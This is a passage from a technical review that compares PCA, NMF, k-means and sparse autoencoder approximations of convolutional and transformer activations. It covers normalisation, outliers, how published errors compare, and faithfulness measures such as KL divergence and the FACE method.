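An offset therefore never increases the error on the calibration data, and it never reduces the error more than one extra direction would. It takes less storage than a direction because it needs no code for each row. For the 4,900 rows of ResNet-50 activations, an extra direction requires 4,900 codes and 2,048 dictionary entries, while an offset requires only 2,048 numbers.

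An offset can also make no difference. If the activations are (1, 1) and (3, 3), a line through the origin already fits them perfectly. An offset helps most when the activations are far from the origin and vary in directions other than that of their mean, as in the four-point example.

Many people believe that the first uncentred direction is just the mean, so that skipping it gives ordinary PCA. This is exactly true in the example. *A Bias Trick for Centered Robust Principal Component Analysis* (He, Wan and Schweitzer, 2019) restates a theorem by Jorge Cadima and Ian Jolliffe that gives the general condition. If the mean is an eigenvector of the uncentred matrix, centring leaves all the other eigenvectors and eigenvalues unchanged.

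Kim and You give a condition for the two directions to be close. Let λ_max and λ_min be the largest and smallest centred eigenvalues. The cosine of the angle between the first uncentred direction and the mean is at least 1 − ε, ignoring sign, if

‖ȳ‖² ≥ (λ_max − λ_min) / (n(1 − (1 − ε)²))

In the example, ‖ȳ‖² is 18 and the eigenvalues are 18 and 2, so the formula guarantees a cosine of at least 0.88, or an angle of at most 28 degrees. The true angle is zero, so the guarantee is quite loose. Whether the condition is met depends on how large the mean is compared with the spread. Kim and You suggest that it becomes easier to meet as n increases, but the eigenvalues are sums over the rows, so they also grow with n, and more data from the same source won't generally help.

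*Compressibility* (Mukherjee and Zhang, 2022) found that, for measurements of gene activity in single cells, the first direction of uncentred PCA was "almost" collinear with the mean, and centring made little difference to how well PCA brought similar cells together. Those measurements are non-negative, like activations after a ReLU, so something similar seems plausible for convolutional networks. It would still need checking for each layer, especially before the ReLU, where positive and negative responses can cancel and leave a small mean.

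### Why PCA can rebuild impossible activations

When activations are non-negative, every entry of A^T A is non-negative. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which Honeine cites, the first uncentred direction then has no negative entries, under mild conditions. The codes along that direction are also non-negative, so NMF with one component can use it and reach the same error, which is 18 in the example.

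Later directions are at right angles to the first, so if the first has only positive entries, each later one must have both positive and negative entries. After centring, the codes also have both signs, because along each direction they add up to zero over the calibration data. PCA therefore rebuilds an activation vector by starting from the mean and adding or subtracting a multiple of each direction, and the result can have negative entries, which a ReLU never outputs. For example, the one-direction fit to the four points rebuilds a new activation vector, (0, 9), as (−1.5, 7.5).

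We can correct the negative entries by setting them to zero. This can't increase the error, because the true activations are never negative. Here it halves the squared error, from 4.5 to 2.25. However, the reconstruction is then no longer a linear function of the codes and may have a higher rank. If we approximate the layer before its ReLU, the ReLU sets negative entries to zero anyway.

According to Zhang and colleagues, NMF has two limitations compared with PCA, its sign restriction and its lack of an offset. Without an offset, NMF has to use its components to represent the average activity. In the example, its only component points along the mean, so no component is left to represent the contrast between the two channels.

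An offset would solve only part of this problem. Udell and colleagues describe a model that fits an offset together with the components, instead of subtracting the mean beforehand. With one component, the best such model for the four points leaves an error of 10, which is better than 18 but much worse than PCA's 2. For example, the offset (1, 3) and the direction (1, 0) give this error by reproducing the first channel perfectly and replacing the second by its mean. The error remains large because the activations mainly vary by one channel rising as the other falls, and a single non-negative direction can't represent that.

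The offset also changes what a code means. A code of zero means that the activation is average along that direction in centred PCA, but that the component is absent in NMF without an offset.

### Batch normalisation

Many convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, apply batch normalisation between a convolution and its ReLU. As Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, set out, it transforms each channel's output y into

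γ(y − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over a batch of images, and γ and β are numbers that the network learns. After training, the layer normally uses fixed averages of μ and σ instead of computing them from each batch. All four numbers are then constants, so batch normalisation only scales and shifts each channel.

A preceding convolution can absorb both changes. If y = w·x + b, where w holds the channel's weights, and s = γ/σ, then the normalised output is

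(sw)·x + s(b − μ) + β

We multiply the channel's weights by s and replace its bias with s(b − μ) + β. We can then remove the normalisation layer without changing the function the network computes. If we fit a low-rank approximation before the normalisation, we can also fold the scale and shift into the second of the two thin layers.

Folding does not change what the network computes, but the approximation can depend on whether we fit it before or after the normalisation. If the approximation includes an offset, the shift does not affect the fit, because the mean moves by the same amount. Scaling a channel by s multiplies its errors by s and its squared error by s². Fitting after the normalisation is therefore the same as fitting before it with each channel weighted by its s².

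Suppose that in the four-point example the scale is 10 for the first channel and 1 for the second. The table gives the squared errors for one direction with an offset.

| Where we fit | Error before normalisation | Error after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Before normalisation | 2.0 | 101 |
| After normalisation | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Each fit is the best in its own units. The fit after normalisation uses a direction almost parallel to the first channel, because errors in that channel now count a hundred times as much. The next part of the network receives the normalised values, which is a reason to prefer this fit.

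Even the normalised units are partly arbitrary, however. Multiplying a channel by a positive number before a ReLU has the same effect as multiplying it afterwards. You can therefore make one channel ten times larger and the next layer's weights for that channel ten times smaller without changing the network's outputs, but PCA would find different directions in the two versions.

Batch normalisation can also affect what the network learns. Potgieter and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and a larger one, VGG-16, on CIFAR-10, each with and without batch normalisation. Batch normalisation led to fewer zeros after the ReLU in all but the last convolutional layer of the small network, but to more zeros in VGG-16.

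They also measured how compact and well separated the activation clusters were, using the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread within clusters with the distance between their centres. Batch normalisation generally improved the clusters when they grouped images by class. With k-means, it helped VGG-16 overall, but in the small network it helped only at the last layer.

This is only indirect evidence about approximation error, because the researchers averaged each channel over positions and rescaled every vector to length 1 before clustering. The two versions of VGG-16 also differed in learning rate and test accuracy (86% and 79%), so the clusters may partly reflect how well each network had learned the task.

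### Choosing the scale of each channel

Standardisation subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Udell and colleagues recommend it before PCA because squared error counts a one-unit error equally in every channel, so the model may fit poorly if typical errors differ between channels. In the example with one channel multiplied by 10, standardisation restores the original result because it gives both channels the same variance.

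Standardisation gives every channel equal variance, so a channel that barely responds counts as much as one that responds strongly. This can amplify noise. A channel that is always zero has a standard deviation of zero, so we can't divide by it and have to leave the channel out.

Subtracting the mean also turns zeros into non-zero numbers, so a sparse matrix takes more memory and compute. This matters after a ReLU because many of the outputs are zero. In the network that *Efficient and Accurate Approximations* studies, between 49% and 95% of a convolutional layer's responses are zero. Udell and colleagues suggest leaving the data unchanged and dividing each column's squared error by that column's variance. This preserves the zeros and also works for NMF.

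Another method, from Bushnaq and colleagues, scales directions by their effect on the next layer. It first applies PCA and rescales each direction to a variance of 1, which removes the original differences in size. It then uses the next layer's gradients to find the directions that affect that layer most, and rescales them accordingly. The resulting directions had fewer interactions between layers than PCA directions in a small CIFAR-10 classifier, but were not substantially better in two language models.

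### Layer normalisation

Transformers usually use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation over the features of each activation vector. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, and the learned scale and shift applied afterwards are constants. But dividing by the standard deviation is nonlinear because its value depends on the vector, so we can't fold that division into the weights.

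In a normalisation layer, every input feature affects the standard deviation, which affects every output feature. To keep this from obscuring the other connections, Bushnaq and colleagues split normalisation into two steps. The first computes the variance and stores it as a separate feature, which they exclude from their change of basis. The second divides the other features by the standard deviation.

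Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation, so squared error before it can be a poor guide to the error after it. For the vector (100, 1, −1, 0), rebuilding the 100 as 90 gives a squared error of 100 but changes no normalised value by more than 0.003. Rebuilding the 1 and the −1 as zeros gives a squared error of 2 but changes two of the normalised values by about 0.023. PCA on the unnormalised vectors would put most weight on rebuilding the 100 accurately.

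### Very large activations

Convolutional networks can also have a few activations much larger than the rest. Potgieter and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Nils Bjorck and others, which found that, without batch normalisation, a small subset of the activations in deeper layers grows uncontrollably during training.

One such value can determine the first direction. If we add a fifth row, (100, 0), to the four activations and use no offset, the first direction becomes almost exactly the first channel and captures 99.5% of the energy. But the error on the original four rows rises from 18 to about 46, half of their energy. With the mean as the offset, their error rises from 2 to about 9.5, because the large value distorts both the mean and the direction.

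An offset solves the problem completely only if the large value is constant. If a third channel were 100 in every row, subtracting the mean would reduce it to zero, and PCA would need no component for it. Subtracting the mean doesn't remove the variation in a channel that is large in some rows and small in others.

Udell and colleagues describe versions of PCA that are less sensitive to outliers. One uses the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only linearly for large ones, so a single extreme value has less influence. Other methods remove outlying rows before fitting. They should then centre the data on the mean of the remaining rows, but those rows aren't known in advance.

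He, Wan and Schweitzer solve this by appending the same large constant to every row and running a method that does no centring. The constant makes the first direction follow the mean of whichever rows remain, and the later directions are close to those of centred PCA. On the flower measurements, a constant about five times the length of the mean was enough to reduce the eigenvalue error to almost zero.

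In neural networks, removing outliers will improve the fit for ordinary activations, but the approximation may reconstruct the extreme ones badly, and later layers may depend on them.

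## Which method reproduces convolutional activations most closely?

By the Eckart–Young theorem, neither NMF nor k-means can reproduce the calibration data more accurately than PCA with the same number of components. Only measurements can show how large PCA's error is and how much larger the other two methods' errors are.

### Three methods on three networks

In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues applied PCA, NMF and k-means to the last layer before the class scores in the image classifiers ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. They fitted each method separately to each of ten ImageNet classes, with 16,000 images per class, and averaged the results. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class, so many of the 16,000 are presumably crops of the same photographs.

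The table gives the relative errors, with the share of energy lost in brackets.

| Network | PCA | NMF | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 0.60 (36%) | 0.63 (40%) | 0.72 (52%) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.54 (29%) | 0.57 (32%) | 0.66 (44%) |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.73 (53%) | 0.75 (56%) | 0.84 (71%) |

The percentages are the squares of the errors, assuming the paper uses the usual unsquared relative error. It doesn't state this, but it calls the measure "relative ℓ2", which suggests an unsquared norm. If the errors are already squared, PCA loses 54% of ResNet-50's energy instead of 29%.

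The paper doesn't give the number of components either, but we can estimate it from the codes. In k-means, one code out of k is non-zero, so the share of zeros is 1 − 1/k. The paper reports a share of 0.95, which after rounding fits any k from 19 to 22, and 20 is the most likely.

PCA reproduces the activations most closely. Compared with PCA, NMF loses only 3 to 4 percentage points more energy, while k-means loses 14 to 17 points more. The network matters more than the choice between PCA and NMF, and even PCA is less accurate on MobileNetV2 than k-means is on ResNet-50. None of the methods fits closely, since PCA loses at least 29% of the energy on every network.

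### Why the ranking depends on the measure

Fel and colleagues also compared the methods on four other measures. Each cell below lists EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 in that order.

| Measure | Better | PCA | NMF | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | higher | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Instability | lower | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 |
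| Distance between distributions | lower | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 |
| Distance from real activations | lower | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

Sparsity is the share of codes that are zero. The paper's text defines it as the share that are not zero, but the numbers only make sense the other way round. When each method has 20 components, PCA uses all 20 to describe each ResNet-50 activation vector, NMF uses about 11 and k-means uses one.

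To measure stability, Fel and colleagues fitted each method to different subsets of 1,000 images, paired the resulting dictionary columns as well as possible and compared their directions. They describe the score as a cosine similarity, but lower is better in their results, so it is presumably one minus the similarity. K-means is the most stable method and PCA by far the least.

Some of PCA's instability is real, because its directions can rotate when their eigenvalues are nearly equal. The measure also makes non-negative dictionaries look more stable than PCA. For the activations (4, 1), (5, 2), (1, 4) and (2, 5) from the previous section, the two k-means centres are (4.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 4.5). These centres represent opposite patterns but have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so confusing them would add only 0.4 to the score, whereas confusing two PCA directions would add 1 because they are at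 right angles.

PCA directions also have no natural sign, since a direction and its opposite give the same reconstruction. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) allows for sign flips when matching dictionaries, but the 2023 paper doesn't mention doing so.

The third measure, the 1-Wasserstein distance, treats the real and rebuilt activations as two clouds of points. It is the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. The paper calls it FID, which normally means a different formula for judging generated images. The calculation can pair a rebuilt activation with any real one, so an approximation that merely swapped two images' activations would still get a perfect score. PCA does best on ResNet-50 and NMF on EfficientNetV2, and the two tie on MobileNetV2. K-means reduces the whole cloud to about 20 points, but it scores much worse than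 both other methods only on MobileNetV2.

The last measure is the distance from each rebuilt activation to the nearest real one. K-means comes first or ties for first on every network. Fel and colleagues explain that its centres lie near real activations, while PCA's negative values worsen its score. This measure does not assess accuracy, since replacing every activation with the same real one would give a perfect score.

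Fel and colleagues choose NMF as the best compromise. That is reasonable for explaining a network, but for compression, PCA's lower error matters more than sparse codes or stable directions. None of the five measures involves the rest of the network, so they can't show whether the approximation changes its predictions.

### One class or all, pooled or spatial

The choice of rows can change the error as much as the choice of method. Suppose (4, 1) and (5, 2) come from one class and (1, 4) and (2, 5) from another. PCA with one direction and an offset, fitted to all four points, leaves a squared error of 2, or 10% of the variance. Fitting the first class with just its mean and no directions leaves a squared error of 1, which is 2% of the class's energy but 100% of its variance. Fitting each class separately can therefore reduce the absolute error while greatly lowering the share of variance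 explained.

In real classifiers, training tends to pull the final activations of each class towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, ten classes would give ten points, and nine directions around the mean would reproduce all ten. Within a single class, PCA describes only the variation that remains. Fel and colleagues point out that it may therefore miss a concept that appears in every image of the class, such as a dog's head. With an offset, that concept becomes part of the mean.

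Pooling can also hide variation. Suppose instead that one image has activations (4, 1) and (1, 4) at two positions, and another has (5, 2) and (2, 5). The pooled activations are (2.5, 2.5) and (3.5, 3.5), and a single direction reproduces them exactly. If the four positions are kept as separate rows, a single direction without an offset loses 20% of the energy. Fel and colleagues probably used pooled activations, because in their theory the class score is a linear function of the layer's output. Their errors would probably be larger on unpooled feature maps.

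### Depth, width and training

Fel and colleagues also applied their measures to the output of four successive blocks of ResNet-50, and the results tended to be best at the last block. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, found a similar pattern in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Just before the final linear layer, about ten directions captured most of the energy, out of 512 channels in ResNet-18 and 2,048 in ResNet-50.

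Before the last block, however, the activations were close to low-rank only if Sanyal and colleagues had trained the network with a penalty that pushed its activations towards a low-rank subspace. This contrast may exaggerate the effect of depth, because they treated all 16,384 activations of an image before the last block as one row, so the same pattern at two positions counted as two patterns.

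In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of network, including ResNet-18, at up to five widths, from a quarter to four times the standard size. In each layer they counted the directions that PCA needs to explain 95% of the variance, treating each position as a separate row, and called the remaining channels redundant. When they doubled the width, the number of directions needed increased but usually less than doubled, so the number of redundant channels usually more than doubled.

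A wider layer therefore needs more directions, but fewer relative to its number of channels. We expect it to have the larger error when k is fixed at 20, and the smaller error when k is a fixed fraction of the channels.

Casper and colleagues found no consistent relationship between depth and redundancy, so the trend in ResNet-50 may not be general. Redundancy also grew with width in networks trained on random labels. A low rank is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything that generalises.

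Poor training can lower the rank too. Saini and Papalexakis (2018), in *A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network*, trained a small network on 25% to 100% of a dataset of handwritten digits, with test accuracy ranging from 83% to 95%. They then ran NMF on the test images and the activations of both convolutional layers, using one shared set of codes. The less training data the network had seen, the lower NMF's error, which was also lower when the network had seen only some of the digits. The pattern also held for a version of AlexNet, a larger network.

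Saini and Papalexakis conclude that a poorly trained network maps its inputs into a lower-dimensional space, which is plausible because such a network has learned fewer distinctions. But they reported absolute errors, which also fall when activations are smaller, so rank may not explain the whole difference in error.

Further training can instead lower the rank of activations in the final layers, because neural collapse removes variation within each class. The final rank can differ even between networks of the same width. For ten classes, *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) gives one solution whose class scores have an effective rank of 8.9, close to the nine dimensions of neural collapse, and another with an effective rank of 4.3. Effective rank is a smoothed count of directions that gives little weight to very small singular values.

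### Results from newer vision models

Many newer vision models have negative activations, which rules out ordinary NMF. Researchers often use semi-NMF instead, which requires non-negative codes but allows negative numbers in the dictionary. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested semi-NMF on DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. DINOv3 divides an image into patches and computes an activation vector for each. The researchers fitted every method to ImageNet's training images and measured the squared error on its validation images as a share of the variance.

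| Method | Non-zero codes per patch | Variance lost |
|---|---|---|
| k-means, 16,384 centres | 1 | 51% |
| Semi-NMF | 256 | 30% |
| PCA | 256 | 29% |
| Sparse autoencoder, 16,384 columns | 379 on average | 17% |

K-means does surprisingly well for a method that stores one label per patch. The sparse autoencoder in the table uses more codes than PCA, but a variant with only 64 non-zero codes lost just 21% of the variance. The Eckart–Young limit doesn't apply here because different patches use different columns, as with the mixtures of factor analysers.

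The gap between PCA and semi-NMF is only one percentage point. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found similarly small gaps in two sets of activation vectors computed from satellite data. With 16 components, PCA explained 69.6% of the variance in the first set and NMF explained 68.4%. In the second set, PCA explained 51.9% and NMF 50.3%. Requiring non-negative codes therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly in quite different kinds of model.

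The effect of depth is less consistent. Beattie and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders had larger errors in DINOv3's later layers than in its earlier ones, and in larger versions of the model than in smaller ones. This is the opposite of the trend in ResNet-50. Part of the reason may be that DINOv3 doesn't learn from class labels, so it isn't directly trained to represent images of the same class similarly. But these comparisons use raw squared error, which also increases with the size of the activations.

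Fel, Lubana and colleagues included ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, in their comparison. On ConvNeXt and three transformers, sparse autoencoders were more accurate than semi-NMF and convex NMF with the same number of non-zero codes. (Convex NMF builds its dictionary from weighted averages of real activations.)

With 2,000 dictionary columns, a standard sparse autoencoder explained 89.5% of the variance in activations from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, compared with 67.4% for semi-NMF and 55.5% for convex NMF. But between training runs with different random seeds, the average similarity of matched columns was only 0.54 for the autoencoder, compared with 0.93 for both kinds of NMF.

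The more accurate method was less stable, as with PCA and k-means. But this trade-off may be avoidable. When Fel, Lubana and colleagues required the autoencoder's columns to stay close to averages of real activations, it explained 89.3% of the variance with a stability of 0.93.

### How to compare two published errors

Four of the results above look almost identical once we convert them to the share lost.

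| Source and method | Published figure | Share lost | Rows | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues, PCA on ResNet-50 | error of 0.54 | 29% of energy | one class at a time | about 20 |
| Beattie and colleagues, PCA on DINOv3 | error of 0.288 | 29% of variance | all ImageNet classes | 256 |
| *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, PCA | 0.696 explained | 30% of variance | satellite data | 16 |
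| Fel, Lubana and colleagues, semi-NMF on DINOv2 | 67.4% explained | 33% of variance | all ImageNet classes | 2,000, about 200 in use |

The first error is probably unsquared, which is the only reason it looks almost twice the second. The two match after squaring, but this is a coincidence, because one is a share of energy and the other a share of variance, and the second fit uses about 13 times as many components on far more varied images. Beattie and colleagues also measured their error on images they had not used for fitting. Fel, Lubana and colleagues standardised the activations first, which gives weak channels as much influence as strong ones. Without these details, we can't tell whether a lower figure comes from a better method or an easier test.

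A single dominant direction can make even a correctly normalised figure misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a vision model in which the first principal component holds 96% of the variance. A sparse autoencoder left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but that was 34% of the variance outside the first component. An intervention on 50 neurons cut the length of the largest activation vector from 57 to 2.3 times the median, and the first component's share of the variance to 4%. The unexplained share of the total variance then rose to 41%, while the unexplained share outside the first component rose only from 34% to 43%.

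*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports explained variance because raw error depends on the scale of the activations. This is sensible, but it doesn't correct for a dominant direction. The paper's sparse autoencoder explained 99.8% of the variance in patches of aircraft images. To judge that figure, we would also need to know how much of the variance the first component holds.

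## Does a small reconstruction error mean that the network behaves the same?

Not necessarily, because later layers can magnify an error in one direction and almost erase an error in another. Reconstruction error counts both equally.

### Why the direction of an error matters

Let a be the activation vector at the cut and δ the reconstruction error, so that the second part of the network, g, receives a + δ instead of a. For small errors,

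g(a + δ) ≈ g(a) + Jδ

The matrix J is the Jacobian of g, with a row for each output and a column for each channel. Each entry is the rate at which its row's output changes with its column's channel. To first order, the change in output is therefore the error multiplied by J, the sensitivity of the later layers.

Suppose the activations are a₁ = 10 and a₂ = 0.4, and the predicted class beats its nearest rival by 0.1·a₁ − 2·a₂. The margin is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

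| Rebuilt activations | Length of the error | Margin | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 0.4) | 2 | 0.4 | unchanged |
| (10, 0.6) | 0.2 | −0.2 | changed |

Rebuilding the vector as (10, 0.6) changes the class with a tenth of the error, because the margin is 20 times as sensitive to the second channel as to the first. In the worst direction, an error of 0.1, or 1% of the vector's length, would be enough to change the class.

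PCA is prone to this kind of error. Suppose the two channels are uncorrelated over the calibration data, with standard deviations of 5 and 0.2, and the second channel has a mean of 0.6. With one direction and the mean as offset, PCA captures 99.8% of the variance by keeping the first channel and replacing the second with 0.6. It rebuilds (10, 0.4) as (10, 0.6). The second channel has only 0.2% of the activation variance but causes 39% of the variance in the margin.

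*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) defines the importance of a direction as its variance times its sensitivity. Salfati projected the activations in blocks 3 to 8 of GPT-2, a small language model, onto their leading PCA directions and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 47 with all 768 directions, 145 with the top 256, which hold about 99.9% of the variance, and 3,441 with the top eight, which hold about 95%.

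Salfati's formula doesn't explain the collapse. He also found that sensitivity was roughly uniform across the 768 directions, so importance should be as concentrated as variance. A few extreme activations that hold most of the variance may explain the collapse better.

*Features that Make a Difference* (2024) tested this more directly by adding random errors to the layer outputs of several language models. The length of an error correlated only weakly with the change in the model's loss, but a distance weighted by the gradient, which measures sensitivity, was a strong predictor of that change.

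Compression theory mostly leaves this problem open. *Theoretical Guarantees for Low-Rank Compression of Deep Neural Networks* proves bounds on the mean squared error of one layer's outputs before the activation function, but these bounds don't cover how much the later layers magnify that error.

### Where the first-order argument breaks down

Sensitivity differs between inputs, so averaging it separately from the error can be misleading. Suppose an approximation makes a squared error of 4 on half of the images and 0 on the rest, and the squared sensitivity is 10 on the same half and 0 on the rest. Multiplying the averages gives 2 × 5 = 10, but the true average effect is 20. *Mind the Approximation* (2026) found such a dependence between a layer's input activations and its output gradients in every model it examined, including the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B.

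The formula also assumes that errors are small. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) scaled the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders to different lengths. As the length increased, the change in the model's predictions typically stayed almost flat at first and then rose roughly linearly. A sensitivity measured with tiny errors would miss that rise.

This is also a concern for convolutional networks, because the errors were large in the comparison by Fel and colleagues. But the class scores are a linear function of the layer they approximated, so the first-order formula is exact for the scores, however large the error. Only the conversion from scores to probabilities is non-linear.

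### Ways to measure faithfulness

Researchers can instead run the network on the reconstructed activations and see how its behavior changes. They use several measures, each of which misses some differences.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same top prediction | the predicted labels before and after | lost confidence, changes among the other classes |
| Accuracy kept | the share of correct labels before and after | new mistakes that offset corrected ones |
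| Change in one class score | the score of the image's own class | a rise in a rival's score |
| KL divergence | the full probability distributions | label changes between nearly tied classes |
| Deletion and insertion | accuracy as components are removed or added | whether the altered activations are realistic |

Accuracy can stay the same even when many predictions change. Suppose a network labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and the approximation corrects five mistakes and introduces five new ones. Accuracy is still 80%, but at least ten labels are different.

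The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the original probabilities p with the new ones q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. If the probabilities of two classes go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.55 and 0.45, the label stays the same but the KL divergence is 0.29. If they go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the label changes but the divergence is only 0.0008. It therefore makes sense to report both the KL divergence and how often the label changes.

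Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested measures of faithfulness. They took a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 classes and wrote its final layer as an explanation, with one direction and one importance score per class. This explanation is perfect by construction. They then replaced the importance scores with random numbers and computed the class scores from the altered explanation.

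The top prediction still matched in 97.5% of cases, but half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, which ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.862. That is almost as bad as the 0.883 measured when the directions were random too. The test that Zhang and colleagues designed for ICE uses only the reconstructed activations, so it still gave a perfect result with random importance scores. It can show that a reconstruction is faithful, but not that the explanation ranks the concepts correctly.

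Kumar and Ahuja propose computing each class score as a sum of the concept codes, weighted by their importance, and measuring the errors across all classes. The choice of measure can change which method ranks higher. In tests on the convolutional network VGG11, reported in the supplement to the published version, *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), ICE matched the top prediction for 93.7% of images with an average score error of 3.58, while a sparse autoencoder matched only 62.4% but had an average error of 0.47.

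This test is stricter than replacing the activations, and it isn't entirely fair to every method. CRAFT's importance scores measure how much of the variation in the output each concept causes, and CRAFT doesn't present them as weights in a sum. CRAFT could therefore do poorly on this test even if its reconstruction is fairly faithful.

Deletion and insertion test the ranking of components by importance. In a deletion test, researchers set the codes to zero one component at a time, starting with the most important, and record how fast accuracy falls. Insertion starts with all codes at zero and adds the components back in the same order. Kumar and Ahuja object that setting a code to zero may not remove a concept cleanly, and that the result may be unlike any real activation. The network's response to such an activation may reveal little about how it handles ordinary images.

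The deletion score also depends on the accuracy on the full reconstruction, because Bhusal and colleagues define the score as the average drop from that accuracy. If the accuracy starts at 40%, the score can't exceed 0.4, even with a perfect ranking.

### Adding the network's predictions to NMF

Bhusal and colleagues' method, FACE, includes faithfulness in the fit itself. It looks for non-negative codes and a non-negative dictionary that minimise

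½‖A − U V^T‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

where p and q are the network's predicted probabilities for the original and rebuilt activations. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, this is ordinary NMF.

The usual NMF updates no longer work, because the penalty depends on the classifier. FACE instead starts from a non-negative version of the SVD and takes small steps that reduce the total loss. After each step, it sets any negative entries to zero. It stops when the loss changes by less than 0.001. The network's weights stay fixed.

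The starting point makes a large difference. For the ImageNet class "Golf", starting from the SVD led to a final KL divergence of 0.09, compared with 1.49 from a random start.

Bhusal and colleagues support the penalty with Pinsker's inequality:

Σ |p_i − q_i| ≤ √(2 · KL(p ‖ q))

A small divergence therefore guarantees a small total change in the probabilities. On ImageNet, FACE's average divergence for ResNet-34 was 0.220, so the average total change was at most 0.66.

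This guarantee doesn't ensure that the label stays the same, since a divergence of 0.205 is enough to turn probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.49 and 0.51. Because 0.220 is an average, the divergence can also be much larger on individual images. The inequality applies to any reconstruction, including those of ICE and CRAFT, so it favors FACE only if FACE's measured divergence is lower.

Bhusal and colleagues add that minimising reconstruction error alone offers no such guarantee. This isn't strictly true, because the Lipschitz bound of Kůr and colleagues provides one, though it can be weak. Bhusal and colleagues also argue that a small divergence makes the output respond almost linearly to changes in the codes. This doesn't follow, because the penalty compares predictions only at the reconstruction, not at nearby points.

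### How much does the penalty help?

Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT on ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2, using 25 components per class. They used 10,000 images from ten ImageNet classes, 5,000 from five classes of COCO (everyday scenes) and 4,000 from four classes of CelebA (celebrity faces). The original networks had classified all of these images correctly. The table gives the ImageNet results.

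| Method | ResNet-34, squared error | ResNet-34, KL | MobileNetV2, squared error | MobileNetV2, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.117 | 0.469 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.191 | 0.400 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.180 | 0.221 |

ICE has a much lower squared error than CRAFT on both networks but a higher KL divergence. We would expect this if ICE's errors were in more sensitive directions. However, ICE has the lower squared error in all six combinations of network and dataset, but the higher divergence in only three.

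The squared errors may not be comparable either. They are averaged over matrix entries and not corrected for the size of the activations. ICE normally works on activations before pooling, while the other two methods work on them after pooling. Errors of +1 and −1 at two positions both add to the squared error before pooling but cancel after it. Bhusal and colleagues describe the pooled matrix only for FACE, so it is unclear whether they ran ICE on the same matrix.

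CRAFT and FACE are easier to compare, because both apply NMF to pooled crops. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, FACE's squared error is 10% higher than CRAFT's and its divergence is 8% lower, so it is slightly less accurate but slightly more faithful. With MobileNetV2, FACE's divergence is 45% lower and its squared error is 6% lower. The penalty can't explain the lower squared error. If both methods fitted the same matrix and found their best solutions, CRAFT would have the lower squared error, because it minimises only that. FACE has the lower squared error in four of the six combinations, which suggests that differences in the optimiser or the data also contribute to its advantage.

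An appendix gives further reason to doubt that the KL penalty helps. Bhusal and colleagues varied λ on ImageNet with ResNet-34 and found a divergence of 0.302 for every value they list from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵, and a higher divergence for all the larger values. No value they list therefore did better than a penalty so weak that it was practically absent, and none matched the 0.220 in the main results. These findings are hard to reconcile with another test, in which they replaced the KL penalty with one on the squared change in class scores. The divergence rose from 0.220 to 0.315, so the KL penalty does seem to have had some effect.

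The evidence is better on CelebA, where FACE's accuracy on the reconstructions did not fall much even with λ = 10⁵. With ResNet-34, FACE's divergence was 0.021, compared with 0.110 for CRAFT and 0.212 for ICE. The results for MobileNetV2 were similar.

On ImageNet, very strong penalties increased the divergence. At λ = 10⁵ it was 1.744, almost six times as high as with a negligible penalty. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that it is harder to match probabilities for 1,000 classes than for the four in CelebA. That is plausible, but the increase points to a failure of the optimiser, because a stronger penalty on the divergence could never increase the divergence if the optimiser always found the best solution.

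FACE needs a separate fit for each class and a suitable λ for each dataset. Bhusal and colleagues didn't run a human study, so we don't know whether the penalty makes the concepts easier or harder to understand. In the class "Gray hair", for instance, CRAFT's top concept was hair, while FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take FACE's result as evidence that the network relies on the face, but no independent test confirmed it.

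### Do matching outputs mean matching features?

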